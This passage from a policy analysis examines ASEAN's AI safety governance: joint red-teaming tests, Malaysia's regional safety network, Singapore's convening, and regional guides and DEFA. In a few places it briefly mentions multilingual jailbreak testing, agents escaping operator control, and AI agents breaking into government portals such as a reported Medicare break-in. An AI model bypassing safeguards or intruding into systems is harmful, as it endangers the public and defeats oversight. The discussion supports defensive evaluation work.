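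Access to the models is harder to get. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each joint test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing answers. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agent round, but Singapore's team ran them and scored them with its own methods. Canada, which is much richer, also has no recorded role in running models, so money isn't the only explanation. Perhaps neither country wanted the job. Whatever the reason, a partner that only writes questions and marks answers can't repeat the test when the model changes. Adan and colleagues recommended that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test.

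The nine ASEAN members that joined Singapore at the 2026 challenge were in a similar position. They sent experts and gained experience, while IMDA chose the subject and ran the event. This is a reasonable way to begin. For the next challenge, Cambodia could choose a subject such as health advice, write the marking scheme and run the test itself with technical help from Singapore.

Sharing a test can spoil it. The organisers of the multilingual round put their prompts in a public repository, where other countries can check and reuse them but developers can also train on them. One compromise is to publish a small sample and let each country keep the rest private, run the test itself and share only the totals.

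Other countries then have to trust those totals. In the agent round, Australia, Japan and South Korea reviewed Singapore's marking of the English answers, and markers worked without seeing the automated judges' verdicts. These checks catch careless work but can't settle political disagreements. A Thai and a Cambodian marker may honestly disagree about whether an answer on their countries' border dispute is biased. An average of their marks would mean very little, so the joint report should give both marks.

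### Local harms or severe risks?

Testers in the region also have to choose what to test for. Some would focus on local harms, such as bad medical advice in Lao or ethnic stereotypes in Malay. Others worry more about severe risks, such as models that help carry out cyberattacks or agents that escape their operators' control.

The main argument for testing for local harms is that others are unlikely to do it. Britain's institute already tests models for dangerous cyber skills, with more staff and better access to unreleased models than anybody in ASEAN is likely to have. If it finds that a model can break into a server, that finding also holds in Jakarta. It is much less likely to ask Lao nurses how their patients describe a fever. Testing for local harms also requires only the public version of a chatbot, and mistakes in the test are unlikely to be dangerous.

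Those who would prioritise severe risks can reply that the amount of harm should matter more than the division of labour. A single attack on a hospital system or payment network could hurt more people than a year of biased answers, and many countries in the region have weak cyber defences. Relying on Britain also assumes that it will share its findings, and a government may keep the most alarming ones to itself. Even Singapore looks beyond local harms. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities from an international scientific meeting, examines the risks of autonomous agents in detail, according to the web page for Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*.

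Separating what a model can do from what its safeguards allow narrows the disagreement between the two sides. A model's ability to attack a network probably depends little on whether the user writes in English or Vietnamese, so repeating British capability tests in Hanoi would add little. Whether its safeguards hold may depend a good deal on the language, since safeguards outside English were weakest against jailbreaking in the multilingual round. A Vietnamese team could therefore contribute to work on severe risks by checking whether requests refused in English are also refused in Vietnamese. It would need secure storage and an agreed way to report failures privately to the developer, because criminals could use a list of prompts that bypass the safeguards.

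A single scam may be a local harm, but the total harm from fraud can be enormous, and scam messages have to be convincing in the victim's own language. Fraud would be a sensible first subject for a shared ASEAN test.

The region may learn more about its exposure to cyberattacks by testing its own systems than by testing models. A government could run a publicly available agent against an isolated copy of its tax portal, see how far it gets, and fix the vulnerabilities it finds. This doesn't require early access to frontier models, and the fixes would also help against human hackers.

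## Convenor states and the ASEAN AI Safety Network

A convenor state brings other governments to agreement by hosting, drafting, paying or chairing, but has no power to compel them. No ASEAN official has the job of starting a shared fraud test, for example, so one of the eleven governments has to propose it, write a first draft, host the meetings and keep the other ten interested until they agree. Malaysia has tried to convene the region on AI safety through ASEAN AI SAFE, the voluntary network that ASEAN's leaders declared in October 2025. Singapore has mostly convened through science and testing, and a senior Philippine politician once promised that his country would do it through law.

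### What makes a state a convenor

Several other roles look similar, and one government can hold more than one of them at a time.

| Role | What the state does | How the role differs from convening |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Runs the meetings for a fixed term | A chair can spend its year on an agenda that others wrote |
| Leader | Acts first, or has enough weight that others follow | Others can copy a leader without agreeing to anything |
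| Donor | Pays for staff, training or equipment | A donor may not mind whether the recipients agree with one another |
| Neutral host | Provides the venue and stays out of the argument | A convenor usually has a draft of its own and wants it to pass |

A good test of a convenor state's influence is whether the other states would have agreed to much the same thing, at about the same time, without its work. Nobody can know this for certain, but it helps to ask who wrote the first draft, who paid the staff, and whether the work continued after the state stopped being chair.

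A convenor needs trust, drafting skill, money and technical standing. In a hypothetical example, ASEAN's members want to warn one another about serious AI incidents and have to agree on a deadline for doing so. Ten governments would accept anything from 3 to 10 days. The eleventh has only one official for the job and won't accept less than 14 days. Because the decision requires consensus and no deadline is acceptable to all eleven, they reach no agreement.

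A convenor could offer to pay for a second official. If that brings the eleventh government's minimum down to 7 days, any deadline from 7 to 10 days will pass. The convenor then chooses the deadline by writing one of those numbers into the draft, and the other governments will probably leave it alone because reopening the question could make the whole deal fail. Technical standing helps the convenor persuade sceptics that a ministry can assess an incident within a week. The convenor also needs the eleventh government's trust, because it would not know what to offer unless that government was willing to admit that it had only one official.

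A country with middling technical skills can sometimes convene others better than the most advanced country can. This may be because convening depends on trust, which a government can't easily bring in from outside the way it can hire drafters or borrow engineers.

### How Malaysia started the network

At the ASEAN digital ministers' meeting in Bangkok in January 2025, Malaysia's minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that his country would lead the creation of a regional AI safety network. The ministers endorsed the project. Malaysia had just taken over as ASEAN chair, and it had launched its National AI Office a month before.

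The digital ministry then ran a feasibility study through the Malaysia Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution and consulted the other members, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). The centre is part of MyDIGITAL, an agency under the ministry, and belongs to a network of technology centres run by the World Economic Forum. Malaysia therefore provided both the idea for the network and the people who studied its feasibility. In August, ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao Kim Hourn, confirmed that leaders would endorse the network in October. The Sun Malaysia's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025) gave early 2026 as the date for the first rollout.

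The leaders adopted the declaration in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). Nine months from endorsement to declaration is quick for ASEAN, whose members took more than three years to negotiate and sign DEFA, their binding digital pact, but a non-binding declaration is much easier to agree on.

It also left open how the network would operate and how to fund it sustainably. The leaders told ministers to work this out, according to CADE, and Malaysia was to bring a formal proposal to the next digital ministers' meeting. In December, the US-ASEAN Business Council expected the ministers to approve that proposal in Hanoi in mid-January 2026 and the headquarters to follow early that year (*ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026*, 2025).

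It is unclear how much the ministers settled in Hanoi. Gobind announced afterwards that they had endorsed the declaration and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). The ministers did decide on the city, but their endorsement added less because their heads of government had already adopted the declaration. The article mentions no budget, staff numbers or opening date, all of which the formal proposal needed to cover.

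The opening date then slipped.

| Date of the statement | When the network was due to start |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Early 2026 |
| December 2025 | Early 2026, once ministers approved the details |
| May 2026 | "Late this year" |
| July 2026 | "Within this year" |

The May date comes from Kao's *Opening Remarks, China-ASEAN Artificial Intelligence Industry Innovation Center* (2026), and the July date comes from Kao's speech in Shanghai. As of July 2026, the network had a declaration, a host city and a plan, but had not opened. It is unclear whether it has opened since.

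An opening ceremony in the last week of December would keep Kao's promise, but a named director, committed funding and a first project with a deadline would be better evidence that the network works. A launch can come well before an institution is ready, as it did with Malaysia's own safety institute, which was still unfinished months later.

The unfinished funding model may explain the delay, though this is a guess. A year's delay is understandable for an organisation of eleven governments, but frontier developers release several generations of models in that time, and any ministry that was counting on the network's help in early 2026 has had to manage without it.

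### What the network may do

The declaration gives the network a broad list of tasks. According to CADE, these include sharing knowledge, coordinating research, encouraging work across disciplines and supporting national and regional safeguards. Participation is voluntary, and the network's outputs will not bind members. MyDIGITAL also lists building capacity and promoting the adoption of AI safety practices among the tasks, and says the network will follow ASEAN's existing AI guides and its roadmap for responsible AI.

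Neither account lists testing models or collecting incident reports among the network's tasks. The wording is broad enough to allow both, since "coordinating research" might well include a joint fraud test. But someone would have to propose this work, and any government that disliked the idea could stay out.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a tax portal in Laos. Here is what the network could and couldn't do:

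1. The Lao government decides whether to tell the network. It has no duty to, and it may prefer to keep quiet about a weak portal.

2. If it does tell the network, the secretariat can warn the other ten members and put Lao officials in touch with an expert in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur. This could save days, and it might be the most valuable thing the network ever does.

3. The secretariat can ask the developer for its logs. The developer can refuse, because the network has no legal power over companies. Laos would have to use its own law, if it has one that fits.

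4. The network can write guidance on protecting portals from agents. It can't make Thailand or Cambodia follow it, or inspect whether they have.

The network can spread a warning quickly but can't require anyone to send one. That is still an improvement on September 2026, when the email about the Medicare break-in sat unread in Canberra and ASEAN had no body designated to receive a similar warning.

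Kao has suggested a more ambitious role. In Beijing in May, he said that AI SAFE could join ASEAN-China cooperation on regulatory sandboxes, which would "help test AI model compliance" and support a shared governance framework. It isn't clear what the models would have to comply with, since Vietnam was the only ASEAN member with a binding AI law by mid-2026. The network also isn't a regulator, so it has no rules to relax. It could play a more modest but useful role by arranging a joint trial between Vietnamese and Chinese regulators and passing on what they learned.

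In the speech, Kao also made a promise to one outside power on behalf of a body that had not yet opened. Kao said the region must "move beyond" AI governance principles and focus on deployment. That might be fair, because ASEAN has plenty of principles. But a safety network that begins as a support service for an industry centre may find it awkward to publish unfavourable findings about the products displayed there.

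### Who steers it and who pays

A governing council of ASEAN senior officials is to set the network's direction while the secretariat runs its daily work, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council. This makes sense for a body that needs eleven governments to cooperate, but it fits less well with the declaration, which, as CADE notes, names civil society as a partner alongside academia and industry. Partners can attend workshops and write papers, but if only officials sit on the council, outside groups can't put a subject on the agenda that officials would rather avoid, such as how a ministry uses facial recognition.

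Soon after Gobind's announcement, the Kuala Lumpur think tank ISIS Malaysia published *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states’ ability to mitigate risks*, a commentary that cited ASEAN's human rights commission as an example of governments and civil society working together. The example is discouraging because the commission also works by consensus and can't compel a government to answer a complaint. If the safety network copies it, outside groups will probably be heard but gain little else.

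The network's development will depend as much on its funding as on the council. Suppose it needs eight staff and some workshops, at an invented cost of $1.25 million a year. Split equally, that is about $114,000 per member, which is trivial for Singapore but would pay several officials in Timor-Leste. If Malaysia paid the whole amount, it would spend the equivalent of more than a quarter of what its government has set aside in 2027 for AI Malaysia, the national AI corporation. Companies or Dialogue Partners could pay instead, and some probably would, but then the staff would have a reason to choose projects their funders like.

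A reasonable compromise would be for Malaysia to pay for the office and core staff, as hosts often do, and for members to pay for the projects they join. Thailand and Cambodia, for example, could share the cost of a test on scam messages without waiting for Brunei to agree. The poorest members would need a waiver, or they would drop out of the projects meant to help them.

### Is Malaysia the right country to do this?

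ISIS Malaysia argued that the National AI Office had to build expertise and working rules at home before it could be a credible regional leader. ISIS Malaysia also proposed that the network grow in phases, starting with definitions and guidelines, then training and pilot projects, and finally a lasting network of governments and outside groups.

The worry about expertise was reasonable and still is. Nearly two years later, Malaysia was still building its own institutions, and a country in that position can't show its neighbours how to evaluate a model.

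But this matters less for a convenor than for a leader. Malaysia has to get officials from eleven countries to meet, agree on something small and do it. It doesn't need to run the region's best tests if Singapore will lend testers and methods. Malaysia did well as a convenor in 2025, when every member accepted the declaration, including governments that agree on little else. ISIS Malaysia was probably right that one network is more practical than eleven separate institutes.

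The phased plan is less convincing because it starts with definitions and guidelines, which ASEAN already produces most easily. The network could spend its first two years on a glossary. It would learn faster by starting with a pilot, such as 300 prompts about bank scams in Malay, Thai and Khmer, and then writing the definitions the testers needed. Three willing members could do this before the secretariat opens.

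### Singapore's kind of convening

Singapore has convened on AI in a different way, by bringing together experts first and governments later. In April 2025 it invited more than 100 researchers to a meeting on AI safety, timed to coincide with a large machine learning conference in the city. They came from American and Chinese universities and from several of the leading AI companies. The result was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which sorts research problems into three areas:

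- Development is about how to build systems that behave as intended.
- Assessment is about how to measure the risks of a system, including abilities its makers didn't expect.
- Control is about how to monitor a system after release and step in when something goes wrong.

The list is based on defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. For a medical chatbot in Khmer, development would include training it to give the right dose, assessment would test whether it does, and control would let a clinic switch it off after a nurse reports a mistake. The document also argued that rivals share an interest in some safety research, such as ways to verify what a system can do, and could work on it together without giving up a competitive advantage.

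The researchers agreed on which questions deserve study, which is much easier than agreeing on the answers, so "consensus" is a generous word. Their agreement binds no government or company, and nobody knows how many of them changed what they worked on afterwards. Even so, Singapore got American and Chinese scientists to put their names to the same list when their governments agreed on little about AI, and it repeated the exercise in 2026. This looks like real convening, because Singapore hosted the meeting, helped with the drafting and kept the process going without holding any office that required it to.

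Singapore has also tried to gather governments at the United Nations. It founded the Forum of Small States in 1992, and in 2024 it and Rwanda published an AI playbook for small states. In September 2026 it proposed common rules and testing standards for AI. This was well timed, because governments had held their first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva that July. According to Kao, that meeting ended with the message that concrete action before the next one would matter as much as principles.

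The proposal's testing standards have much better prospects than its common rules. Common rules would have to satisfy the United States and China, which Singapore can't pressure, and countries that disagree about free speech will disagree about what a chatbot may say. But countries can agree on how to count incomprehensible answers without agreeing on which answers to forbid, and Singapore has the technical standing to draft the testing standards. Even if the UN effort produces only testing standards, a ministry in Vientiane wouldn't have to invent its own method.

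Singapore's plans for its year as ASEAN chair are less concerned with safety. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reported in June that the country would promote shared AI tools and make it easier for firms to use data across borders. Josephine Teo, its minister for digital development, said Singapore would build on the Philippines' efforts to get small firms to use AI.

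Safety could fit into this agenda, but someone would have to add it. If 50,000 small firms in the region use the same assistant to write contracts or answer customers, a single fault affects all of them. Singapore could make it a condition that an independent tester checks every shared tool in each language ASEAN offers, and that all eleven governments can see the results. This would benefit Singapore's own testing industry, and the other members would accept it more readily than a separate safety initiative because they want the tools.

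### The Philippines' promise

In January 2024, Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the Philippines would propose a legal framework for AI to ASEAN when it chaired the bloc in 2026. He wanted to base the framework on the country's own draft legislation.

The plan had problems from the beginning. Romualdez led a chamber of the legislature, but the president and his ministers conduct ASEAN diplomacy. The region was also moving toward voluntary guidance rather than a shared law. Within weeks, ASEAN had adopted its voluntary guide on AI governance and ethics, which Kao (2025), in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, called a "baseline standard" for the region. The plan also depended on a Philippine AI law to serve as the model for the regional one, and Woo and Yeoh's survey still listed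 that law as a proposal in July 2026.

The chairmanship's main product on AI was to be much milder, a leaders' declaration on AI for micro, small and medium-sized enterprises, with an action plan. Kao said in July that the declaration would develop talent and readiness among small firms through public-private partnerships, and that leaders were due to adopt it at the summit in November 2026. It is unclear whether they did, although nothing Kao described seems likely to have provoked a veto.

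During the Philippine year, ASEAN also adopted principles on online scams and ministers signed DEFA, both of which bear more directly on AI risks. The Philippines deserves little of the credit for DEFA, however. The Centre for International Law's *CIL ASEAN News Update* (2025) lists a statement by ASEAN's economic ministers that the negotiations were substantially complete in October 2025, when Malaysia was chair.

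| | Malaysia | Singapore | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year as chair | 2025 | 2027 | 2026 |
| Main AI project | Regional safety network | Scientific consensus, testing tools and standards | Legal framework, later AI for small firms |
| Who did the drafting | A centre under its digital ministry | Its officials, with invited researchers | The legal framework was to follow a domestic bill |
| Did the work continue outside the year as chair? | Yes, but the opening slipped | Yes, it began well before 2027 | Singapore plans to build on the small-firm work |
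| Technical standing | Still building its institute | The strongest in ASEAN | No dedicated AI body in Woo and Yeoh's survey |

On this evidence, Malaysia and Singapore have both acted as convenors. The Philippines fulfilled its duties as chair, including finishing work that others had started, but it doesn't seem to have convened anyone on the legal framework. It may deserve more credit for its work on small firms if the action plan produces results.

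### Chairs that change every year

Each ASEAN chair serves for one year, which is long enough to adopt a document but usually too short to build an institution. The safety network was Malaysia's priority in 2025. The Philippines gave higher priority to small firms in 2026, and Singapore will focus on AI adoption and data in 2027. An official who joined the project at the start will have worked under three different agendas by the time the network has operated for a full year.

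A convenor can get around this by keeping its project after it gives up the chair. Malaysia has done so, and a permanent secretariat in Kuala Lumpur should protect the work better than a promise from each new chair. Still, the network kept to its timetable while Malaysia was chair and fell behind afterwards. One case proves very little, and the 2026 work was harder because it involved money. But a summit gives its host a public deadline and a strong reason to meet it, and the network had no comparable deadline after the summit.

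ASEAN's digital ministers meet in Brunei in January 2027. They could ask Malaysia to report there, and every January after that, on how many staff the network has, who pays them and which projects they have finished. Malaysia may find the money for the network to avoid the embarrassment of reporting no progress two years in a row.

### The host's own industry

Governments that spend years on a regional project usually expect to benefit from it themselves. As ASEAN chair, Malaysia counted the network among its "Priority Economic Deliverables", and MyDIGITAL described the aim as balancing innovation with safeguards. Around the time of the summit, The Sun Malaysia quoted Gobind as saying that the country needed a structure that would let it "possess and lead in AI technology". At the Hanoi meeting in January 2026, the ministers also welcomed an ASEAN guide to sustainable data centres, a fast-growing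 industry in Malaysia, which had initiated the guide. Singapore has similar conflicts of interest through its regulator and sovereign wealth fund.

None of this shows that either government has changed a safety project to benefit its companies. A host with no stake in AI might also do a worse job, because it would have less reason to fund the network and fewer people who understand the subject. But a conflict of interest could arise later. If the network's staff found that a Malaysian firm's customer service agent leaked bank details, a secretariat that depends on the Malaysian government for its office and salaries might take longer to publish this than it would a fault in a Thai product.

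Jonas Tallberg's *The Power of the Chair* (2010), which looked at European, trade and environmental negotiations, found that chairs help the parties reach agreements but also tilt the results towards their own preferences. The other parties can accept this when the chair rotates, because each of them gets a turn. Having a permanent host protects ASEAN AI SAFE from the yearly change of chair, but it also means that other members don't get a turn and that any bias towards the host lasts longer.

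Some simple rules would reduce the problem. The director could come from a member other than Malaysia, and officials from the host country could stand aside when the network deals with a Malaysian company. Above all, the network could commit in advance to publishing the results of its joint tests on a fixed date, whatever they show. The network would be wise to adopt such rules before the first awkward case arises, while nobody knows whose company it will involve.

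Closeness to a foreign power raises the same worry on a larger scale. Besides Kao's offer in Beijing, The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026) reported in November that Malaysia wanted to work with China on governance frameworks and regulatory safeguards. There is nothing wrong with this, since many people in the region use Chinese models and their developers are worth talking to. But the network will lose the trust it depends on if the Philippines or Vietnam comes to see it as favouring China, or if it seems to other members to represent the United States. To avoid this, it could offer every Dialogue Partner the same terms and publish them.

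### Two convenors in neighbouring cities

Singapore and Malaysia both want to be Southeast Asia's centre for AI safety work. Having two centres could be wasteful, depending on which work they duplicate.

It can be useful for two convenors to build the same test separately and compare the results, as Singapore and South Korea did with data leaks. Duplicate paperwork, however, is just a burden. If Singapore publishes one form for reporting AI incidents and the network in Kuala Lumpur publishes another, companies will fill in whichever is easier and nobody will be able to count the total number of incidents.

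Meetings are the greatest burden for small states. If two convenors each hold six three-day meetings a year, with a day's travel on either side, attending all of them takes 60 days. An official in Vientiane or Dili works about 220 days a year, so she would spend more than a quarter of her working time on these meetings.

Cybersecurity is a partial precedent. Japan supports a regional training centre in Bangkok, and Singapore has run another since 2019. Both have trained officials from across ASEAN, and neither has displaced the other. This suggests the region can support two training centres, since there are always more officials to teach. It is weaker evidence that the region can support two bodies that write standards, because the aim there is a single set of standards.

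A sensible division of work would follow each country's strengths. Singapore could build the testing tools, train evaluators and keep drafting technical standards. The network could find out what the eleven governments want to test, recruit Khmer and Lao speakers, maintain the only regional incident form and send warnings to the right ministry. Malaysia would have to accept that the methods come from its neighbour, and Singapore would have to let a secretariat it doesn't control decide what some of its testers work on. Both governments may find this hard because each has told its voters that it is the regional leader in AI.

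## Rules written jointly

A single set of AI rules for Southeast Asia could be written jointly, meaning that the states that will use the rules draft them, together or with outside parties. Alternatively, the states could copy another jurisdiction's law, or one government could draft a text and let the others comment on it.

Laos could adopt a deadline for companies to report serious AI incidents in one of three ways. It could copy the European Union's AI Act, which gives makers of high-risk systems up to 15 days in most cases. This would cost almost nothing, and international companies already know the rule, but nobody would have asked whether 15 days suits a ministry in Vientiane. Singapore could instead draft a regional rule and invite Laos to comment, though it could ignore the comments. Or the two countries could write the rule jointly, in which case a Lao official would help choose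 the number of days and the rule could not proceed without Laos's agreement.

Writing rules jointly takes longer, and it works badly when some participants have no lawyers available for the work. Its main advantage is that officials who have debated a rule probably understand it better and are more willing to apply it.

### Three questions

Governments like to call a text "joint" or "regional" whatever its origins, so it helps to ask three questions about it:

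1. **Who held the pen?** Whoever writes the first draft settles most of the wording, because other people object only to what they notice.
2. **Who could change the text?** A right to refuse the text is much stronger than a right to comment on it.
3. **Who must follow it?** Governments may accept almost any wording if it binds nobody.

ASEAN's four main texts on AI give different answers.

| Text | Who held the pen | Who could change it | Who must follow it |
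|---|---|---|---|
| Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (2024) | Singapore | Member states; companies and Dialogue Partners could comment | Nobody |
| Expanded Guide on generative AI (2025) | A working group that Singapore chairs | Member states; a consulting firm gave advice | Nobody |
| Responsible AI Roadmap (2025) | American-funded consultants | Presumably member states; others commented at workshops | Nobody |
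| DEFA (2026) | Member states' negotiators, with Thailand in the chair | Member states; business groups suggested wording | Member states, though the AI part seems to require only cooperation |

Timor-Leste joined ASEAN too late to have a say in the first three, and the DEFA talks were nearly over by then, so all four were written almost entirely without its officials.

### The 2024 guide

ASEAN's digital ministers agreed in February 2023 to produce an AI guide, according to Reuters' *South-East Asia to set 'guardrails' on AI with new governance code* (2023). IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)* states that Singapore led the work and consulted member states, Dialogue Partners and industry. *Two Guides Unveiled at ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN) 2024* (2024), a notice from Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, records that the ministers endorsed the guide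 on 2 February 2024.

In the guide, ASEAN (2024) covers "traditional" AI, meaning systems that predict, classify or recommend, and leaves out military uses. It sets out seven principles:

- transparency and explainability
- fairness and equity
- security and safety
- human-centricity
- privacy and data governance
- accountability and integrity
- robustness and reliability

The guide's practical advice covers how a company supervises its AI, how far people stay involved in decisions, how the company runs its systems and what it tells the people affected. For example, a bank deciding how far to involve people first assesses how much harm a wrong decision could do. It might then have an officer approve every loan the system recommends ("human-in-the-loop"), have the officer watch and step in when needed ("human-over-the-loop"), or let the system decide alone ("human-out-of-the-loop"). The guide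 is voluntary and doesn't override national law.

The guide's four areas of advice have the same headings as Singapore's 2020 Model AI Governance Framework, which it cites, and three of its six case studies are Singaporean. In substance, the region adopted one member's text with changes, which was closer to consultation than to joint drafting. This was reasonable for members without a framework of their own, since it gave them the benefit of Singapore's several years of experience.

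The companies' part in the guide attracted more attention. Reuters' *Exclusive-Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* (2023) reported in October that a confidential draft was circulating for feedback among technology companies, including Meta, IBM and Google. Unlike the EU's planned law, the draft didn't name any uses of AI as unacceptable. EU officials had toured Asia earlier that year to persuade governments to follow their approach. An IBM executive said he was pleased that the guide matched the American NIST framework.

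The evidence that the companies made the guide less strict is weak. The draft was already hands-off while officials were still collecting feedback, and senior officials in three ASEAN countries told Reuters that the EU had moved to regulate before anyone fully understood the technology's harms and benefits. Most of these governments probably wanted a voluntary text anyway.

The stronger complaint is that Google could read the draft months before a Thai patients' group could. The imbalance remains. IMDA lists Microsoft and Google as industry partners of the working group that now handles ASEAN's AI texts, and the group held two of its 2025 meetings alongside events with those companies. The two partners IMDA lists under "academia and civil society" are the ASEAN Foundation, which ASEAN set up, and UNESCO, a UN agency. ASEAN could fix much of this by putting its next draft online for 60 days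 and publishing the comments.

There is also an argument for involving developers early. In *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 4th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting*, Teo told developers that common guidelines would help them meet the region's needs in a more unified way. A developer that ignores ten small markets with separate guides might read one shared guide. But the shared guide is useful only if it contains something the developer wouldn't have done already, and one that closely matches American guidance may not contain much that is new.

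### The expanded guide

The 2024 guide said little about chatbots, although ChatGPT was more than a year old when ministers endorsed it. The following January, ASEAN (2025) published an expanded guide on generative AI for policymakers. It addresses six risks: convincing mistakes, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, leaks of private data, and bias. It makes recommendations in nine areas: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance (ways to show where a picture or text came from), safety research, and AI for the public good.

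According to the guide's appendix on methods, the member states developed it together. But Singapore chaired the working group, and the law firm Baker McKenzie's note on the launch, *Singapore*, describes the nine recommendations as generally similar to those in Singapore's own framework for generative AI. The other members may have agreed with all of the text, but this is the second time that Singapore's domestic policy has provided the outline for a regional document.

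Accenture, a consulting firm, is the only source of outside experts named in the appendix. One of the guide's four case studies is a favourable account of Accenture's internal AI programme, and an Accenture report is the source for the claim that generative AI could be worth nearly S$6 trillion to the Asia-Pacific through 2038. None of this shows that Accenture changed a recommendation. But it sells advice on adopting AI, so ASEAN should have found a second adviser with no commercial interest in AI adoption.

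The guide's treatment of severe risks quickly became outdated. It leaves "frontier and systemic risks" for later because such advanced models were not yet widespread in ASEAN. The model behind the Medicare break-in seventeen months later was not widespread anywhere, because OpenAI had not released it. The guide does cover incident reporting, which Australia turned out to need, as one of its nine areas.

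### The roadmap

ASEAN adopted a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025–2030 on 5 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap 2025-2030 was adopted*. According to the disclaimer on the roadmap's second page (ASEAN, 2025), the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) requested and funded the work, and DAI, an American contractor, is responsible for the contents. The main tables credit Access Partnership, a consultancy whose earlier research brief supplied much of the method. People from across the region took part in workshops, but the roadmap's authorship is the least regional of the four texts.

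The consultants wrote that "top-down, normative approaches seldom deliver results in ASEAN", which is an odd sentence to find in a plan that a foreign government commissioned. They did act on it, though. Instead of giving every country the same tasks, the roadmap sorts national tasks into three tiers:

- An "emerging" country should write an AI strategy, name a body to carry it out and strengthen basic data protection.
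- A "promising" country should set up a national AI sandbox, help businesses adopt AI and promote tools for reducing risk.
- An "advanced" country should revise its governance frameworks, strengthen cybersecurity against AI risks and build skills in technologies that protect privacy.

This is more useful to a small ministry than another list of principles, because it suggests what to do first. But the order is questionable, because a country can test a medical chatbot before it has a national strategy, and may learn more from the test.

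The roadmap has a similar weakness, in that testing is not one of its eight regional priorities and appears only among the lesser actions. The priorities are public-sector skills, start-ups, digital infrastructure, community participation, data-sharing platforms, dialogue, cross-border projects and a voice in global forums.

### What DEFA binds states to

DEFA is the only one of the four that is binding. ASEAN's ministers signed it on 14 November 2026, on the sidelines of the summit in the Philippines, according to SunStar's *Defa ensures strong growth of Asean’s digital economy* (2026), a wire report from the state news agency. DEFA is mainly a trade agreement, with rules on electronic payments, online consumer protection, data flows and paperless customs.

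States also had much more control over the drafting. CNA's *ASEAN set to sign landmark regional digital economy framework agreement* (2026) reported that Thailand chaired the negotiating committee, which concluded its work in Manila in late May. The EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025), which represents European multinationals, still suggested wording for the draft in March 2025, drawing on existing trade pacts. Jointly written rules often contain clauses copied from elsewhere, which does no harm if the negotiators understood and wanted them.

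The commitment on AI looks thin. The Philippine trade undersecretary, Allan Gepty, described it in September as "cooperation on AI and emerging technologies" (Philippine News Agency, 2026). He added that AI agreements among ASEAN members usually fall under economic and technical cooperation, which tends to mean training workers. The actual programmes "will have to be negotiated among Asean member-states once the Defa becomes effective".

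If that description is complete, DEFA doesn't require any government to test an AI system, report an incident or ban a product. A duty to cooperate is also hard to breach, since a government could arguably meet it by sending one official to one workshop a year. The text may turn out to be stronger, as ASEAN had not yet published it according to a June article on Wired-GOV, a British public-sector news site. ERIA's *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, a brief from a Jakarta research institute, had urged governments to build AI commitments into DEFA. They seem to have included AI but left most of the commitments for later.

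DEFA's rules on source code may matter more to AI safety than its rules on AI. According to CNA, the agreement covers source code protection. In comparable trade agreements, such a clause stops governments from requiring companies to hand over their code as a condition of selling there, often with an exception for regulators conducting an investigation. If the exception is narrow, it could prevent a ministry from examining how a chatbot's safety filter works. The ministry could still test the chatbot without the code by asking it questions and grading the answers. Any member that plans an AI regulator should read this clause closely before changing its laws to match.

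Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said that individual members may also depart from the basic rules for reasons of privacy, commercial confidentiality or national security, according to UA.News' *ASEAN signs first digital economy agreement*, which relayed a Channel NewsAsia report. Members that are ready can start particular projects before the others.

The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* reported that the agreement will enter into force 180 days after signing. That would be 13 May 2027, somewhat later than the "early 2027" officials have mentioned, and it could slip further in some countries. In *How ASEAN is testing the concept of digital multilateralism*, published before the signing, Vietnam's chamber of commerce (VCCI) expected each state to ratify the agreement as well. Governments must also update their own regulations, and The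 Business Times, in *Asean’s economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*, considered the timetable for those updates more important for businesses.

### National rules beneath the common texts

The ASEAN guides leave the details to national governments, which have taken different approaches. The table shows the six members with the most developed rules. The sources are Woo and Yeoh for AI rules and the list in ASEAN's 2024 guide for data protection laws.

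| State | Rules specific to AI | Pending in mid-2026 | General data protection rules since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Binding law, in force since March 2026 | Further implementing rules likely | 2023 |
| Singapore | Voluntary framework, with later versions for generative AI and agents | No sign of a binding law | 2012 |
| Malaysia | Voluntary guidelines | Governance bill, due in parliament in 2026 | 2010 |
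| Thailand | Voluntary guidelines on ethics and generative AI | AI law proposed | 2019 |
| Indonesia | Ministry circulars, guidelines for banks | AI law proposed | 2022 |
| Philippines | None in the survey | AI law proposed | 2012 |

It is unclear how far the four pending laws had advanced by the end of 2026. Woo and Yeoh describe the proposals as a mixture of hard and soft law. Malaysia's bill has the clearest outline. Besides the planned authority, sandbox and incident reporting, it would turn general principles into legal duties and assign responsibility at each stage of an AI system's life.

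Vietnam's law borrows from the EU, which regulates by level of risk, and from the lighter approaches of South Korea and Japan. Woo and Yeoh suggested that the law may show where the rest of the region is heading. It could also influence companies directly, since a lender that has to document its loan-scoring model for Vietnam may find it simplest to use the same documents in Thailand. But Vietnam has only about a seventh of ASEAN's population, so a large developer could just as easily make a Vietnamese version and change nothing elsewhere.

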